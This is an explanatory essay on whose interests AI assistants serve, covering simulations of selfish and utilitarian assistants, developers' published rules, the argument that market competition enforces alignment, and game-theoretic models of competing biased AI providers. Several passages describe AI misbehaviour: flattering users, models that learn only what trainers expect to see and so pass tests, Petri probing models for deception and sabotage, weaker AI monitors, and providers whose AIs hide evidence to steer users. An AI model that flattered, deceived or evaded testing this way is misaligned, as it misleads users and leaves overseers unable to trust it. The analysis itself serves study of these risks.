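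The systems differ in whom they serve. A selfish AI maximises its owner's payoff when it meets an unaided person, which amounts to a λ of 0. A utilitarian AI maximises the sum of both payoffs, a λ of 1. A "human conscious" AI tracks how unaided opponents have done against it and how they would have done against another unaided person. It looks for actions that benefit its owner while those opponents are no worse off, and for actions that benefit the opponents when they fall behind. This rule is closer to a limit on average harm than to a weight. The last type plays as a person would, but with accurate information.

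When all four types of AI were available, 54% of the population ended up with a selfish AI and the rest had none. Adopters had an average wealth of 370 and non-adopters −104, compared with 149 in a society without AI. The average across everyone was about 152, so almost all of the adopters' gain came from non-adopters. By then, the non-adopters could not afford an AI of their own.

Fernandes and colleagues also made one type available at a time, and the table shows where the population settled in each case. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same wealth to 1 when one person has all of it.

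| AI available | Share who adopt it | Wealth of non-adopters | Wealth of adopters | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| Selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 | 0.70 |
| Plays as a person would | 60% | 38 | 229 | 0.38 |
| Human conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |

If everyone had a utilitarian AI, average wealth would be 378, far more than in any of these outcomes. But the first person to give theirs up could exploit all the others, so nobody keeps one. The human conscious AI is the only type that people adopt and that leaves non-adopters better off.

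When the AI systems cost nothing, nearly everyone ended up with a selfish one, average wealth returned to about 150, and inequality was low. Fernandes and colleagues were still uneasy about this, because people may use AI to favour their own group. In a separate model, people cooperate within their own group and obstruct the other group. AI reduces everyone's mistakes by the same proportion, but the larger group benefits more. By their formula, a group with three quarters of the population gains about 67% more per person than the remaining quarter.

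Fernandes and colleagues conclude that some regulation is necessary, and that it should require AI systems to benefit their owners without harming non-adopters. Their simulation cannot show that existing law is too weak, because its inhabitants have no contracts, courts or reputations and cannot refuse a bad deal. It shows only how pure user alignment might work out with no law at all. Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that reputation could serve part of the same purpose as regulation, if people dealt only with those whose AI systems had behaved well. The model gives a reason to doubt that self-interested people would choose a λ of 1 for themselves, even if they would like everyone else to have it.

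### The developer's values

If users won't choose considerate assistants and the law leaves gaps, the developer could set λ for everyone. Someone at the company would then decide how much weight strangers get and what counts as harming them. Korinek and Balwit consider a perfect altruist who runs an AI system for the good of society. If he misjudges what society wants, or society changes its mind, he becomes a dictator. They consider this a significant risk where no democratic process can correct him. A well-meaning developer with hundreds of millions of users could end up in a similar position.

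Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give the worry a mathematical form. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, represent a person's values as a point V in a space of possible values. The person's assistant has its own estimate M of those values. The estimate moves towards V at a rate r as the assistant learns about its user, and towards a fixed point C, which represents the developer's values, at a rate w. It settles at

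M = (rV + wC) / (r + w)

The assistant's values are therefore a compromise between the user's and the developer's. In the model, people also drift towards the values of the assistant they use, with strength α, and towards the values that suit their own circumstances, with strength l. The first drift pulls every user towards C.

Suppose two communities have no contact with each other and their circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1, with a developer in the middle at 0. Without the developer's influence, each community would stay where it was. Tomašev and colleagues use default settings of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for r and 0.05 for l. If w is also 0.1, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them.

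These numbers illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate its size. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, including one where writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, but nobody has measured α over years of ordinary use. In the model, the developer also has a position on every question, whereas a real developer might have no view on most of what divides two communities. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a developer's principles could vary with context, or could penalise only what falls outside a boundary, which would work like a fixed limit and leave people alone inside it.

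Even without the developer's values, the assistant would not be neutral. In the basic version of the model, it learns only from its user and pulls him back toward the values he had when it learned them. If circumstances change at a steady speed, his values lag behind by an amount proportional to (α + r) / (r × l). At the default settings, this is twice the lag of someone whose assistant has no influence on him. The lag is smaller if the assistant learns faster. This result assumes that circumstances determine which values are best for a person, so anyone who thinks it is sometimes right to resist the trends of the time will find the lag less worrying.

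### Why society's preferences are hard to define

A developer can't fully avoid imposing its own values by using society's, because choosing how to combine people's interests is itself a moral decision. Economists combine them with a social welfare function, which takes the utilities of all the members of a society and returns one score for each option. The utilitarian version adds the utilities up. The Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the utility of the person who is worst off. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 2, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. The utilitarian function gives the first policy the higher score, by 22 to 17, and the Rawlsian function gives the second the higher score, by 5 to 2.

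Voting might seem more neutral. But in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet observed that majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on what assistants should do with a request like Nadia's:

- Ana would most like the assistant to make the booking, then to warn the user first, then to refuse.
- Ben prefers a warning, then a refusal, then the booking.
- Chloe prefers a refusal, but she hates being nagged, so she ranks the booking second and the warning last.

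Ana and Chloe prefer booking to warning, Ana and Ben prefer warning to refusing, and Ben and Chloe prefer refusing to booking. Whatever the assistant does, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. Majority voting therefore gives the group no consistent ranking, even though each person has one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules for combining individual rankings into a social ranking, and set some modest conditions. The rule should produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. If everyone ranks A above B, the social ranking should too. The social ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C. No one person's ranking should always prevail. With three or more options, no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

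Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. The formula with λ avoids this problem by adding up amounts of gain and loss, but that requires measuring Nadia's gain and the owner's loss on the same scale. This is easy with pounds and much harder with welfare, since £15 may matter more to the owner of a struggling restaurant than to a comfortable diner.

Korinek and Balwit accept that society has no complete ranking of the options, and propose that an AI system follow the incomplete one that exists. If the assistant could also book every table in town and sell the reservations to the highest bidder, Ana, Ben and Chloe would all put that option last. Society would therefore rank the other three options above it, but have no ranking among those three. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering. On their definition, an AI system violates social alignment only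 if it goes against the partial ordering, so the assistant could either make Nadia's booking or refuse without violating social alignment.

People often write such an ordering down as rights, because rights secure a few things people agree on and leave the rest open. Korinek and Balwit mention human rights and the rights people have over their personal data under European data protection law. They expect larger groups to agree on less. A club might agree on a lot, but humanity as a whole might agree on little more than avoiding extinction and keeping people involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons.

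Unanimity is a demanding standard, so Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement. The majority needed to avoid a contradiction grows with the number of options. Two-thirds of the group supports every step in the circle that Ana, Ben and Chloe made, so a two-thirds rule would allow the contradiction again. With three options, any higher threshold prevents it. With ten options, the threshold must be above nine tenths, because a person with a consistent ranking can agree with nine of the ten steps in a circle.

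A partial ordering leaves most of an assistant's everyday choices unranked. This does no harm when people agree that a choice should be free, as they do about how firms design products. On other questions, Korinek and Balwit say, any choice will be contentious until some political process settles it. In the meantime, a developer still has to train its model to do one thing or another.

### What developers' published rules say

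OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, mostly combines fixed limits with a division of labour. It ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the instructions of the deployer (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines that context alone can displace. For example, a deployer that runs a maths tutor can forbid it to give out answers, and the model should follow that rule even when a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions.

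The model must help users on their own terms. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without a preamble about the ethics of tobacco. The model also must not pursue OpenAI's revenue. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and a good answer tells him that the free plan may well be enough.

Prohibitions are the main protection for third parties. The model must not give detailed instructions for harming people, disclose private information, or write messages that exploit a particular person's insecurities to change his politics. A user can have the office number of the mayor of Toronto, but not her personal mobile. When instructions are vague, the model should also consider third parties' likely preferences and favour methods that cause them little disruption. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it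 should assume that users weakly prefer kindness and human flourishing. That assumption puts a small λ inside the user's own preferences, and an explicit instruction overrides it. An assistant that Nadia told to "sort out dinner on Saturday" would presumably book one table, though it would probably book two if she clearly asked for two.

OpenAI also tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting a user to the authorities on their own initiative. Instead, the company itself monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the same distinction more generally, saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. This follows the same division of labour as before,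 except that a company does part of the work that the argument gave to the law.

OpenAI can also change these rules whenever it likes. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it revised the document in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The September revision placed the root rules above all others and added the ban on pursuing other objectives. The later revisions dealt largely with users in distress, emotional reliance on AI, teenagers and false premises, and the notes list no further change to the order of authority. OpenAI is unelected, but it makes its rules more openly than most companies do, since it publishes them and says that it drew on public input for some of the September changes.

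Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats deployers in much the same way. An airline can stop its assistant from discussing the weather, just as the deployer in OpenAI's maths tutor example can restrict what the tutor says. The constitution's rule for negotiations protects outsiders more than pure user alignment would, because it requires honesty with the other side even when honesty doesn't help the user.

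Both companies let deployers restrict what users can get. OpenAI relies partly on competition to protect users from deployers. It gives deployers broad latitude, expecting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Nadia can switch to another assistant if hers becomes too restrictive, but the restaurant owner has no such option because he was never the assistant's customer.

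## The argument that competition makes developers serve users

OpenAI's hope that overly restrictive deployers will lose business is one case of a general argument about competition. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to one that treats them better, so even a company that cares only about money has a reason to serve them well. If this holds for AI, nobody needs to force developers to align their products with users.

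### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Users can tell how well a product serves them.
2. They can leave for a rival.
3. Developers earn their money from the people they serve.
4. Developers know how to build what users want.
5. What users choose is good for them.
6. Nobody else bears the cost.

Suppose Priya runs a flower stall and pays £15 a month for an AI assistant that does her accounts. The assistant keeps recording her van repairs as stock. Priya notices the mistake, and a rival offers a similar assistant, so the developer will lose her £15 a month if she switches. The developer knows how to correct the fault, and does so to keep her as a customer.

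This outcome depends on each of the first four premises. If Priya never notices the errors, the developer gains nothing by correcting them. If she notices but has six years of records in a format that no other product can read, she will probably put up with the errors. If the assistant is free, and a lender pays the developer to refer stallholders who are short of cash, the developer's real customer is the lender. And if no developer can build an assistant that tells repairs from stock, she can change products every month without getting better accounts.

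When all four premises hold, competition yields products that users choose, but those products may not benefit them. Priya might prefer an assistant that rounds up her profits and calls her a natural businesswoman, and developers competing to win her as a customer would then learn to flatter her. The argument needs premise 5 to infer that what she chooses is good for her, and Hausman would accept that premise only where people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them.

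The argument needs premise 6 to reach "no legislation", because a product can suit its user at other people's expense. For example, an assistant might leave Priya's cash sales out of her tax return. Where the premise is false, general law may protect those people, as tax law does here, but then the conclusion depends on the law as well as on competition.

The premises don't have to hold perfectly. If a tenth of customers notice a fault and leave, that may be enough to make the developer fix it for everyone.

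### Who appeals to competition

Most people who appeal to competition defend only part of this argument. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects customers to reward safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. This is plausible, since a bank that offers its customers a chatbot has good reason to fear what it might tell them. But her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, still wants AI regulated. He told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2025).

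Some people predict that customers and regulators will shape the values of AI systems far more than developers' own values will. Companies that ignore what customers want usually lose out to companies that don't, and both customers and the law already influenced commercial models like GPT-4. There could be exceptions, because training is so expensive that a few firms may become hard to compete with. The prediction also assumes that developers know how to make a system pursue the goals they choose. And because the prediction depends partly on regulation, it doesn't support the view that regulation is unnecessary.

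In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim, that companies will be unable to deploy powerful systems they cannot align. He thinks nobody would be allowed to release a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and concludes that even a company that only wants to win should invest heavily in alignment. Buyers play a small part in his argument, because he expects most of the pressure to come from journalists, employees, boards and governments. He compares the situation to submitting a dangerous drug to the US regulator for approval.

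Some people also hope that aligned systems will become the better or cheaper product, as clean energy did in many places. Solar power cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, so even people who don't care about the climate buy it to save money. RLHF may have followed a similar path. Researchers developed it to make models behave better, and the leading developers adopted it largely because it also made the models more useful. But public policy helped make solar power cheap, and people who draw this comparison tend to want public funding for alignment research too.

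Decker goes further in *AI Alignment is the Default*, arguing that an aligned AI "is simply a capable one". He expects developers to find and fix faults one at a time, as engineers have done with aircraft. His account only partly supports the argument from competition. In his example, the remedy for metal fatigue is mandatory engine inspections, which are a legal requirement. He also says a monopoly would be preferable to a race, because only a company with market power can afford to delay a release while it deals with people's concerns.

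### The case against legislation

Opponents of AI legislation often argue from competition without mentioning alignment. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI. He said that 11 developers had produced models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024. He urged Congress to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones, because compliance costs fall most heavily on small companies and so protect large ones. If he is right, legislation could undermine premise 2 by leaving users with fewer developers to choose from. But his testimony is about competition and innovation, and companies in a competitive, innovative market can still sell products that serve people badly.

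Guillaume Verdon comes closest to the full conclusion. He is a physicist and a leading figure in effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asks about proposals to require independent audits, make AI companies spend a large share of their funding on safety, and hold them liable for foreseeable harm. Verdon replies that companies would spend whatever they needed to make their products reliable enough to sell, and that auditing firms would "naturally pop up" because customers would want proof of reliability. He compares the market's effect on AI to the domestication of wolves, in that people keep running the systems that are useful to them, so those systems survive.

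Verdon's main objection to government involvement is that officials and the largest companies might form a cartel that monopolizes AI. This is a reason to fear legislation even if markets work badly. But when Fridman asks whether there is any argument for caution, Verdon answers that "the market will exhibit caution", because companies and consumers act out of self-interest and won't put money into things that have "negative utility to them".

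Fridman objects that people in markets lack information and that some of them act in bad faith. Verdon answers that this is why we need freedom of information and speech. Free speech does help users find out about bad products, and auditors would too, if customers insisted on them and they were independent of the companies they audit. But neither bears on premise 6, because Verdon's answer gives self-interested buyers no reason to avoid products that harm someone else. He also says nothing in that exchange about the proposal on liability, so it is unclear how much he would leave to general law.

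### What keeps a seller honest

The economic theory behind Verdon's confidence goes back at least to Klein and Leffler (1981), who asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* when a company will keep a promise that no court can enforce. They assumed that customers cannot judge quality before they buy, and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that if a company cheats, all its customers know by their next purchase and never buy that product from it again. Even with this last assumption, which favours customers, the company stays honest only if the future profit it would lose exceeds what it gains by cheating.

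Suppose a developer charges users for its best AI model and makes a profit of $5 a month on each user. By secretly answering their questions with a cheaper model, it could save $8 in computing and make $13. Once users discover this, they all leave and it makes nothing. Discovery can take a long time in this example, unlike in Klein and Leffler's basic model.

Money that arrives later is worth less to the developer. With a monthly discount rate r, it values a dollar in a month's time at 1/(1 + r) dollars today. The value today of honest service for ever, and of cheating for T months, is then

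Honest = 5 / r

Cheating = (13 / r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^T)

Cheating is more profitable than honest service when (1 + r)^T is greater than 1.625. At a monthly discount rate of 1%, honest service is worth $500 per user and a year of cheating is worth $146. Cheating pays more only if discovery takes at least 49 months, so a developer that expects someone to notice within four years earns more by staying honest.

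But users also leave for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a new job or a tighter budget, which gives a developer less reason to protect its reputation with them. If a little under 5% of users leave this way each month, the effective discount rate rises to 6%. Honest service is then worth $83 and a year of cheating is worth $109. Cheating is more profitable if discovery takes nine months or more.

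The number of users doesn't change these thresholds, because a developer with more users has more to lose by cheating but also more to gain. A large user base may still help indirectly, since more people could notice that something is wrong.

More surprisingly, price competition can make cheating more attractive. Suppose rivals force the developer to cut its price by $4.50, so that honest service makes $0.50 a month and cheating makes $8.50. At a discount rate of 1%, cheating now pays if discovery takes seven months, and at 6% it pays if discovery takes two. If competition pushes the profit from honest service down to zero, cheating pays even if users discover it at the first opportunity. Klein and Leffler likewise conclude that at the perfectly competitive price, firms always cheat on any quality that customers can't check before buying.

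Competition therefore has opposite effects on developers' honesty. It gives users alternatives, but it also reduces the profit a developer would lose if its users left. Decker's preference for a monopoly reflects a similar concern, though a monopolist's customers have no alternative.

Klein and Leffler think a competitive market can solve this problem. Customers who understand it will distrust a price too low to reward honesty, so the price of high quality stays up. Companies compete away the extra profit by spending it on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, brand names and expensive signs. This spending works like a deposit that the company forfeits if it cheats. A developer's spending on training may partly work the same way, although a disgraced developer could still try to license its model.

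The theory has other conditions. Klein and Leffler note that a company is more tempted to cheat if customers forget past offences or if new customers who haven't heard of them keep arriving. Reputation also stops working if everyone knows the month in which the company will close. The company has no reason to be honest in that month, so customers won't trust it then, which removes its reason to be honest in the month before, and so on back to the present. Reputation can still work if customers know only that the company will close some day. A developer whose business is growing has more future profit to protect, which should make many AI companies more careful than the example suggests.

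Klein and Leffler leave contract law out of their model to study reputation separately, but they do not argue that courts are unnecessary. They suggest that reputation may be the cheapest way to enforce promises about things that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. An assistant's loyalty to its user is at least as hard to measure.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Early in 2026, a dispute over military contracts showed how users may react when they learn of conduct they dislike. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. Anthropic refused and lost its contract on 27 February. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took its place in a deal worth up to $200 million.

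The next day, the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app from their phones rose by 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9%. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports these figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, along with its figures for new downloads. ChatGPT's downloads fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Claude's rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ChatGPT's one-star reviews in Apple's store increased by 775% that Saturday.

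Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company planned to revise the contract's language on surveillance, according to DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout*. Anthropic let everyone import the memories that another assistant had stored about them for free, a feature previously limited to paying subscribers. This made switching easier, as one would expect from a company competing for a rival's customers.

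The number of people who left for good is harder to estimate. A percentage change in uninstalls can't be converted into a number of people without the previous day's total, and some of those who left may have come back. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reported that the boycott's organisers claimed about 2.5 million pledges to unsubscribe. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reported that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide. Even if every pledge came from a daily mobile user who then left, ChatGPT would have lost about 1% of them, though losing paying subscribers would hurt OpenAI more than that figure suggests.

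More users may leave a product over its price than over its developer's conduct. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, nearly 15% said they would stop using AI tools, and 44% said they would keep their plan. The sample is small and the price rise was hypothetical, so this is weak evidence of what people would do, but it suggests that many of them do not feel tied to one product.

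*Pathways to AGI* takes the surge of interest in Claude as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial success may fit together better than critics had assumed. This view has some merit, because the users who left ChatGPT objected to what OpenAI's technology might do to other people, not to how well it had served them. Self-interested customers would have ignored that concern. But the deal was front-page news, so users didn't have to find out about it for themselves, and they could switch apps in minutes.

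The Pentagon also changed provider over a developer's conduct when it dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards. This counts against Daniela Amodei's remark, although the Pentagon might say that it wanted a more useful product rather than a less safe one. When customers disagree about what a developer should refuse to do, competition rewards the developer for satisfying the customers who are worth most to it.

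### Visible faults and hidden ones

Critics reply that competition rewards developers for correcting faults users can see, but may give them too little reason to correct hidden ones. Suppose a developer has two faults to correct, each at a cost of $1 million, and would lose $5 million in business for each one users noticed. Users are certain to notice the first but have only a 10% chance of noticing the second. Correcting the first saves the developer $5 million, but correcting the second saves it only $500,000 on average, which is less than the correction costs. A developer that cares only about profit will therefore leave the second fault in place, however much harm that fault does.

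This worry also applies to alignment research. Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that much of it is really product development. In her view, methods like RLHF help developers build a chatbot that "sounds good", which is a different problem from building one that is good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Neither used a slur, but one described a Mei Ling and the other a Mei Chen, both shy and studious with demanding parents. The models date from 2023, so this is not evidence about current ones, but it illustrates how training can remove offensive words and leave the stereotypes behind them.

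A reader made a related objection to Decker's essay. Training a model to behave well may change its goals, or it may only teach the model what its trainers expect to see. The two outcomes can look the same in every test the developer runs. If they do, customers cannot tell them apart either, and a model that has only learned what its trainers expect will sell just as well until a situation arises in which the difference matters.

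BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, writes that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that without regulation companies cut corners. It still encourages people to found safety companies, because investors have far more money than charities and a company can build safety directly into a product. Such companies could help people discover faults sooner, which would make cheating less profitable and give developers more reason to look for faults they don't know about.

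### Whether developers know how to build what users want

Even if developers had every incentive to remove hidden faults, they would still need to know how. Premise 4, that they can, is often assumed without argument. It seems close to true for everyday tasks, but it is much less certain for long tasks that users cannot check.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has also given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that places another model in realistic scenarios and tries to get it to deceive, flatter or sabotage. A separate model then scores the tested model's behaviour. Over 2025, the scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially, even as the models became more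 capable.

The scores are good evidence that developers can reduce the misbehaviour they know how to test for, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason. xAI competes in the same market, and Rinehart acknowledges that its record is "a different story altogether". People at the other companies may also have wanted safer models for their own reasons.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, values Petri because it gives his team a score to improve. Having such a score is a real advance, but a developer that trains and selects models to score well on a test like this could end up with models that behave well mainly in the kinds of situations the test covers. Leike wrote that alignment "is not solved" but increasingly looks solvable. Rinehart calls it an open question whether testing can keep pace with more capable models.

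Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 that the problem might get harder because the usual methods depend on people judging what a model produces, and nobody can reliably judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for humans to understand. Decker proposes using AI systems to monitor one another. The reader who criticised his essay replied that the monitors may be less capable than the systems they monitor, and that a company could skip this work to save money and release its model sooner.

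Since 2023, developers have released far more capable models without a complete method for aligning them, and without first reaching the broad agreement on safety that Aschenbrenner thought they would need. He was writing about systems that people believed might destroy humanity, so his prediction could still come true for later models.

If no developer has the method, competition cannot select for it. Every product will have the same weakness, so users cannot avoid it by switching. Demand can still fund research, which was Aschenbrenner's practical point, and the first developer to solve the problem might profit greatly. Legislation cannot supply the method either, but it could fund the search for it or keep some products off the market until someone finds it.

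## Mathematical models of competition between misaligned AI providers

The argument from competition assumes that developers earn their money from the people they serve. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, AI providers have their own interests in what users do and will steer them if they can. Competition can still give a user almost everything a perfectly aligned AI would, as long as the providers want to steer her in sufficiently different directions.

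### The order of play

The model is a game in which each provider first commits to a "conversation rule", which determines how its AI replies at each point in any conversation. In practice, this corresponds to training and releasing an AI. The user learns all the rules and decides how she will question the AIs. A situation is then drawn at random. The user sees one part of it, such as a patient's symptoms, and the providers see another, such as patterns in thousands of medical records. The user converses with the AIs for a set number of rounds and then acts. Everyone receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on the user's action and the true state of the world.

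Each provider chooses its rule knowing that the user will respond in the way that is best for her. The providers' choices form a Nash equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. The theorems apply to every such equilibrium, including the one worst for the user. The approach comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies what an informed party will reveal to someone whose decision it wants to influence.

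A provider's payoff in this game depends on the user's decision, not on whether she consulted that provider. This assumption describes a subscription business poorly, but it is reasonable for a medical AI sponsored by a drug company.

### The market alignment condition

The main assumption concerns the whole market, so no single provider has to be close to the user. It requires that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to hers:

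| w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε, for every a and y

Here a is the user's action, y is the state of the world, u is the user's utility, and U₁ to U_k are the utilities of the k providers. The weights w₁ to w_k are zero or positive and add up to 1. The constant c is the same for every action and state, so it doesn't affect anyone's preferences. Epsilon (ε) is the largest error for any action and state. When ε is 0, the weighted average reproduces the user's preferences exactly.

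Suitable weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them or calculate the average. The weights can't be negative, because a provider that wants the opposite of what the user wants will not act against its own interests to help her.

### Two drug makers

Collina and colleagues motivate the condition with a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, made by different companies, and every patient needs one of them. The doctor gets a payoff of 0.6 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each company gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its drug.

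| Drug the patient needs | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The average of the makers' utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 0.15, so weights of one half each and c = −0.15 give an error of zero. The biases cancel because one maker gains every sale the other loses.

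The bias matters only when the right drug is uncertain. If the patient definitely needs drug B, even maker A prefers B, which gives it 0.6 instead of 0.3. But if there is a 40% chance that the patient needs A, the doctor should prescribe B, while maker A prefers its own drug, from which it expects 0.54 instead of 0.36. Maker A wants its drug prescribed whenever the chance is above 25%, and the doctor wants it only above 50%, so maker A would like to hide the evidence when the chance is between 25% and 50%.

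Suppose both makers' AIs hide something, and an honest AI would raise the doctor's average payoff by 0.02. The makers' payoffs always add up to 0.3 plus twice the doctor's, so an honest AI would raise their total by 0.04, and at least one maker would gain. That maker would release the honest AI and the doctor would use it, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

### Biases that providers share

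Now suppose some patients need no drug, and the doctor also gets 0.6 for correctly prescribing nothing. The makers' average is still her utility plus 0.15 when she prescribes a drug, but it equals her utility when she doesn't. No single constant corrects both cases, and the best one, −0.075, leaves an error of 0.075 in each direction. Unequal weights make the average exceed her utility by more than 0.15 for one of the drugs, so no weights bring ε below 0.075.

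The theorems then guarantee only that the doctor loses no more than 2ε, or 0.15. She may well lose less in this example, because each maker agrees with her exactly about when its rival's drug is better than no drug, and so has a reason to expose needless prescriptions of that drug.

She has no such protection if the providers have exactly the same bias. Suppose a pharmacy chain pays both of them, so that each gets the doctor's payoff plus 0.3 whenever she prescribes anything. There is now a single drug, which half of her patients certainly need and the other half have a 40% chance of needing. Only the providers can tell the two groups apart. With honest advice, she would treat only the first group and get an average payoff of 0.48. The providers prefer her to treat everyone, so both recommend the drug for every patient. She knows this but still follows their advice, since 70% of her patients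 need the drug, and her average payoff is 0.42. Neither provider has a reason to change its advice, because this is the best outcome for both. Adding more providers paid by the same chain would not help her.

One provider with the opposite bias would gain by releasing an honest AI. Suppose an insurer also offers an AI, and its payoff equals the doctor's, plus 0.3 whenever she prescribes nothing. Releasing an honest AI would raise the insurer's payoff from 0.42 to 0.63, and the doctor would switch to that AI.

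Competition therefore removes biases that pull in opposite directions and leaves those that all providers share. Political slants may cancel out if developers' politics differ. A bias toward more usage seems more likely to be shared, since most providers would rather have a user who comes back every day than one who settles her question and leaves. It may not be universal, because a provider that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra question. Competition also leaves in place a bias against treatments that nobody sells, such as a daily walk, because they have no sponsor to argue for them.

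Competition may also make providers more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a result by Raghavan that competing generative models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. If their biases also become more similar, there will be fewer opposing biases to cancel each other out.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, which make different assumptions about how the user behaves and what a perfectly aligned AI could do for her.

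In the simplest case, she consults all the providers and responds optimally. The theorem assumes that a single perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action given everything she and the providers know. This holds, for example, if messages are long enough for an AI to pass on all its evidence. Then, in every equilibrium, she gets at least what the perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. The error counts twice because the average can differ from her utility both in the equilibrium and in the honest alternative.

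Another theorem covers a user who learns only roughly how good each action is. She reports her honest estimates in every round and then chooses by the formula that AI researchers use to infer preferences from choices, where a higher β means a more reliable choice. The theorem also requires her information and the providers' to be substitutes, so that each is worth less to someone who already has the other, like two readings from unreliable thermometers. The two halves of a password would not qualify. Her loss is then at most

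2ε + estimation error + ln(n)/β

where n is the number of actions. With three actions and a β of 20, the last term is about 0.055. The estimation error shrinks as the conversation gets longer, but very slowly. Keeping its main component below 0.1, with a 1% allowance for conversations that fail to converge, takes more than 10²⁶ rounds under the theorem's formula. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

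In the most practical theorem, the user tests every provider and signs up with only the best one, as an employer might after a trial period. She again gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. The theorem requires no assumption about her information, because an honest provider would win her business and she would ignore the rest.

All three proofs assume that providers know how to build the perfectly aligned AI that users want and can release it if they choose to. A "misaligned" provider here is one that is unwilling to do so. Collina and colleagues suggest that the strategic players could also be AI systems that came out of training with the wrong goals. The theorems would then apply if those systems could give honest advice and would do so whenever it served their goals.

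### Why variety is not enough

Combining the answers of several biased AIs does not always give a user the same benefit if the AIs' makers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a courtroom example. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions, the defence lawyer gains only from acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's.

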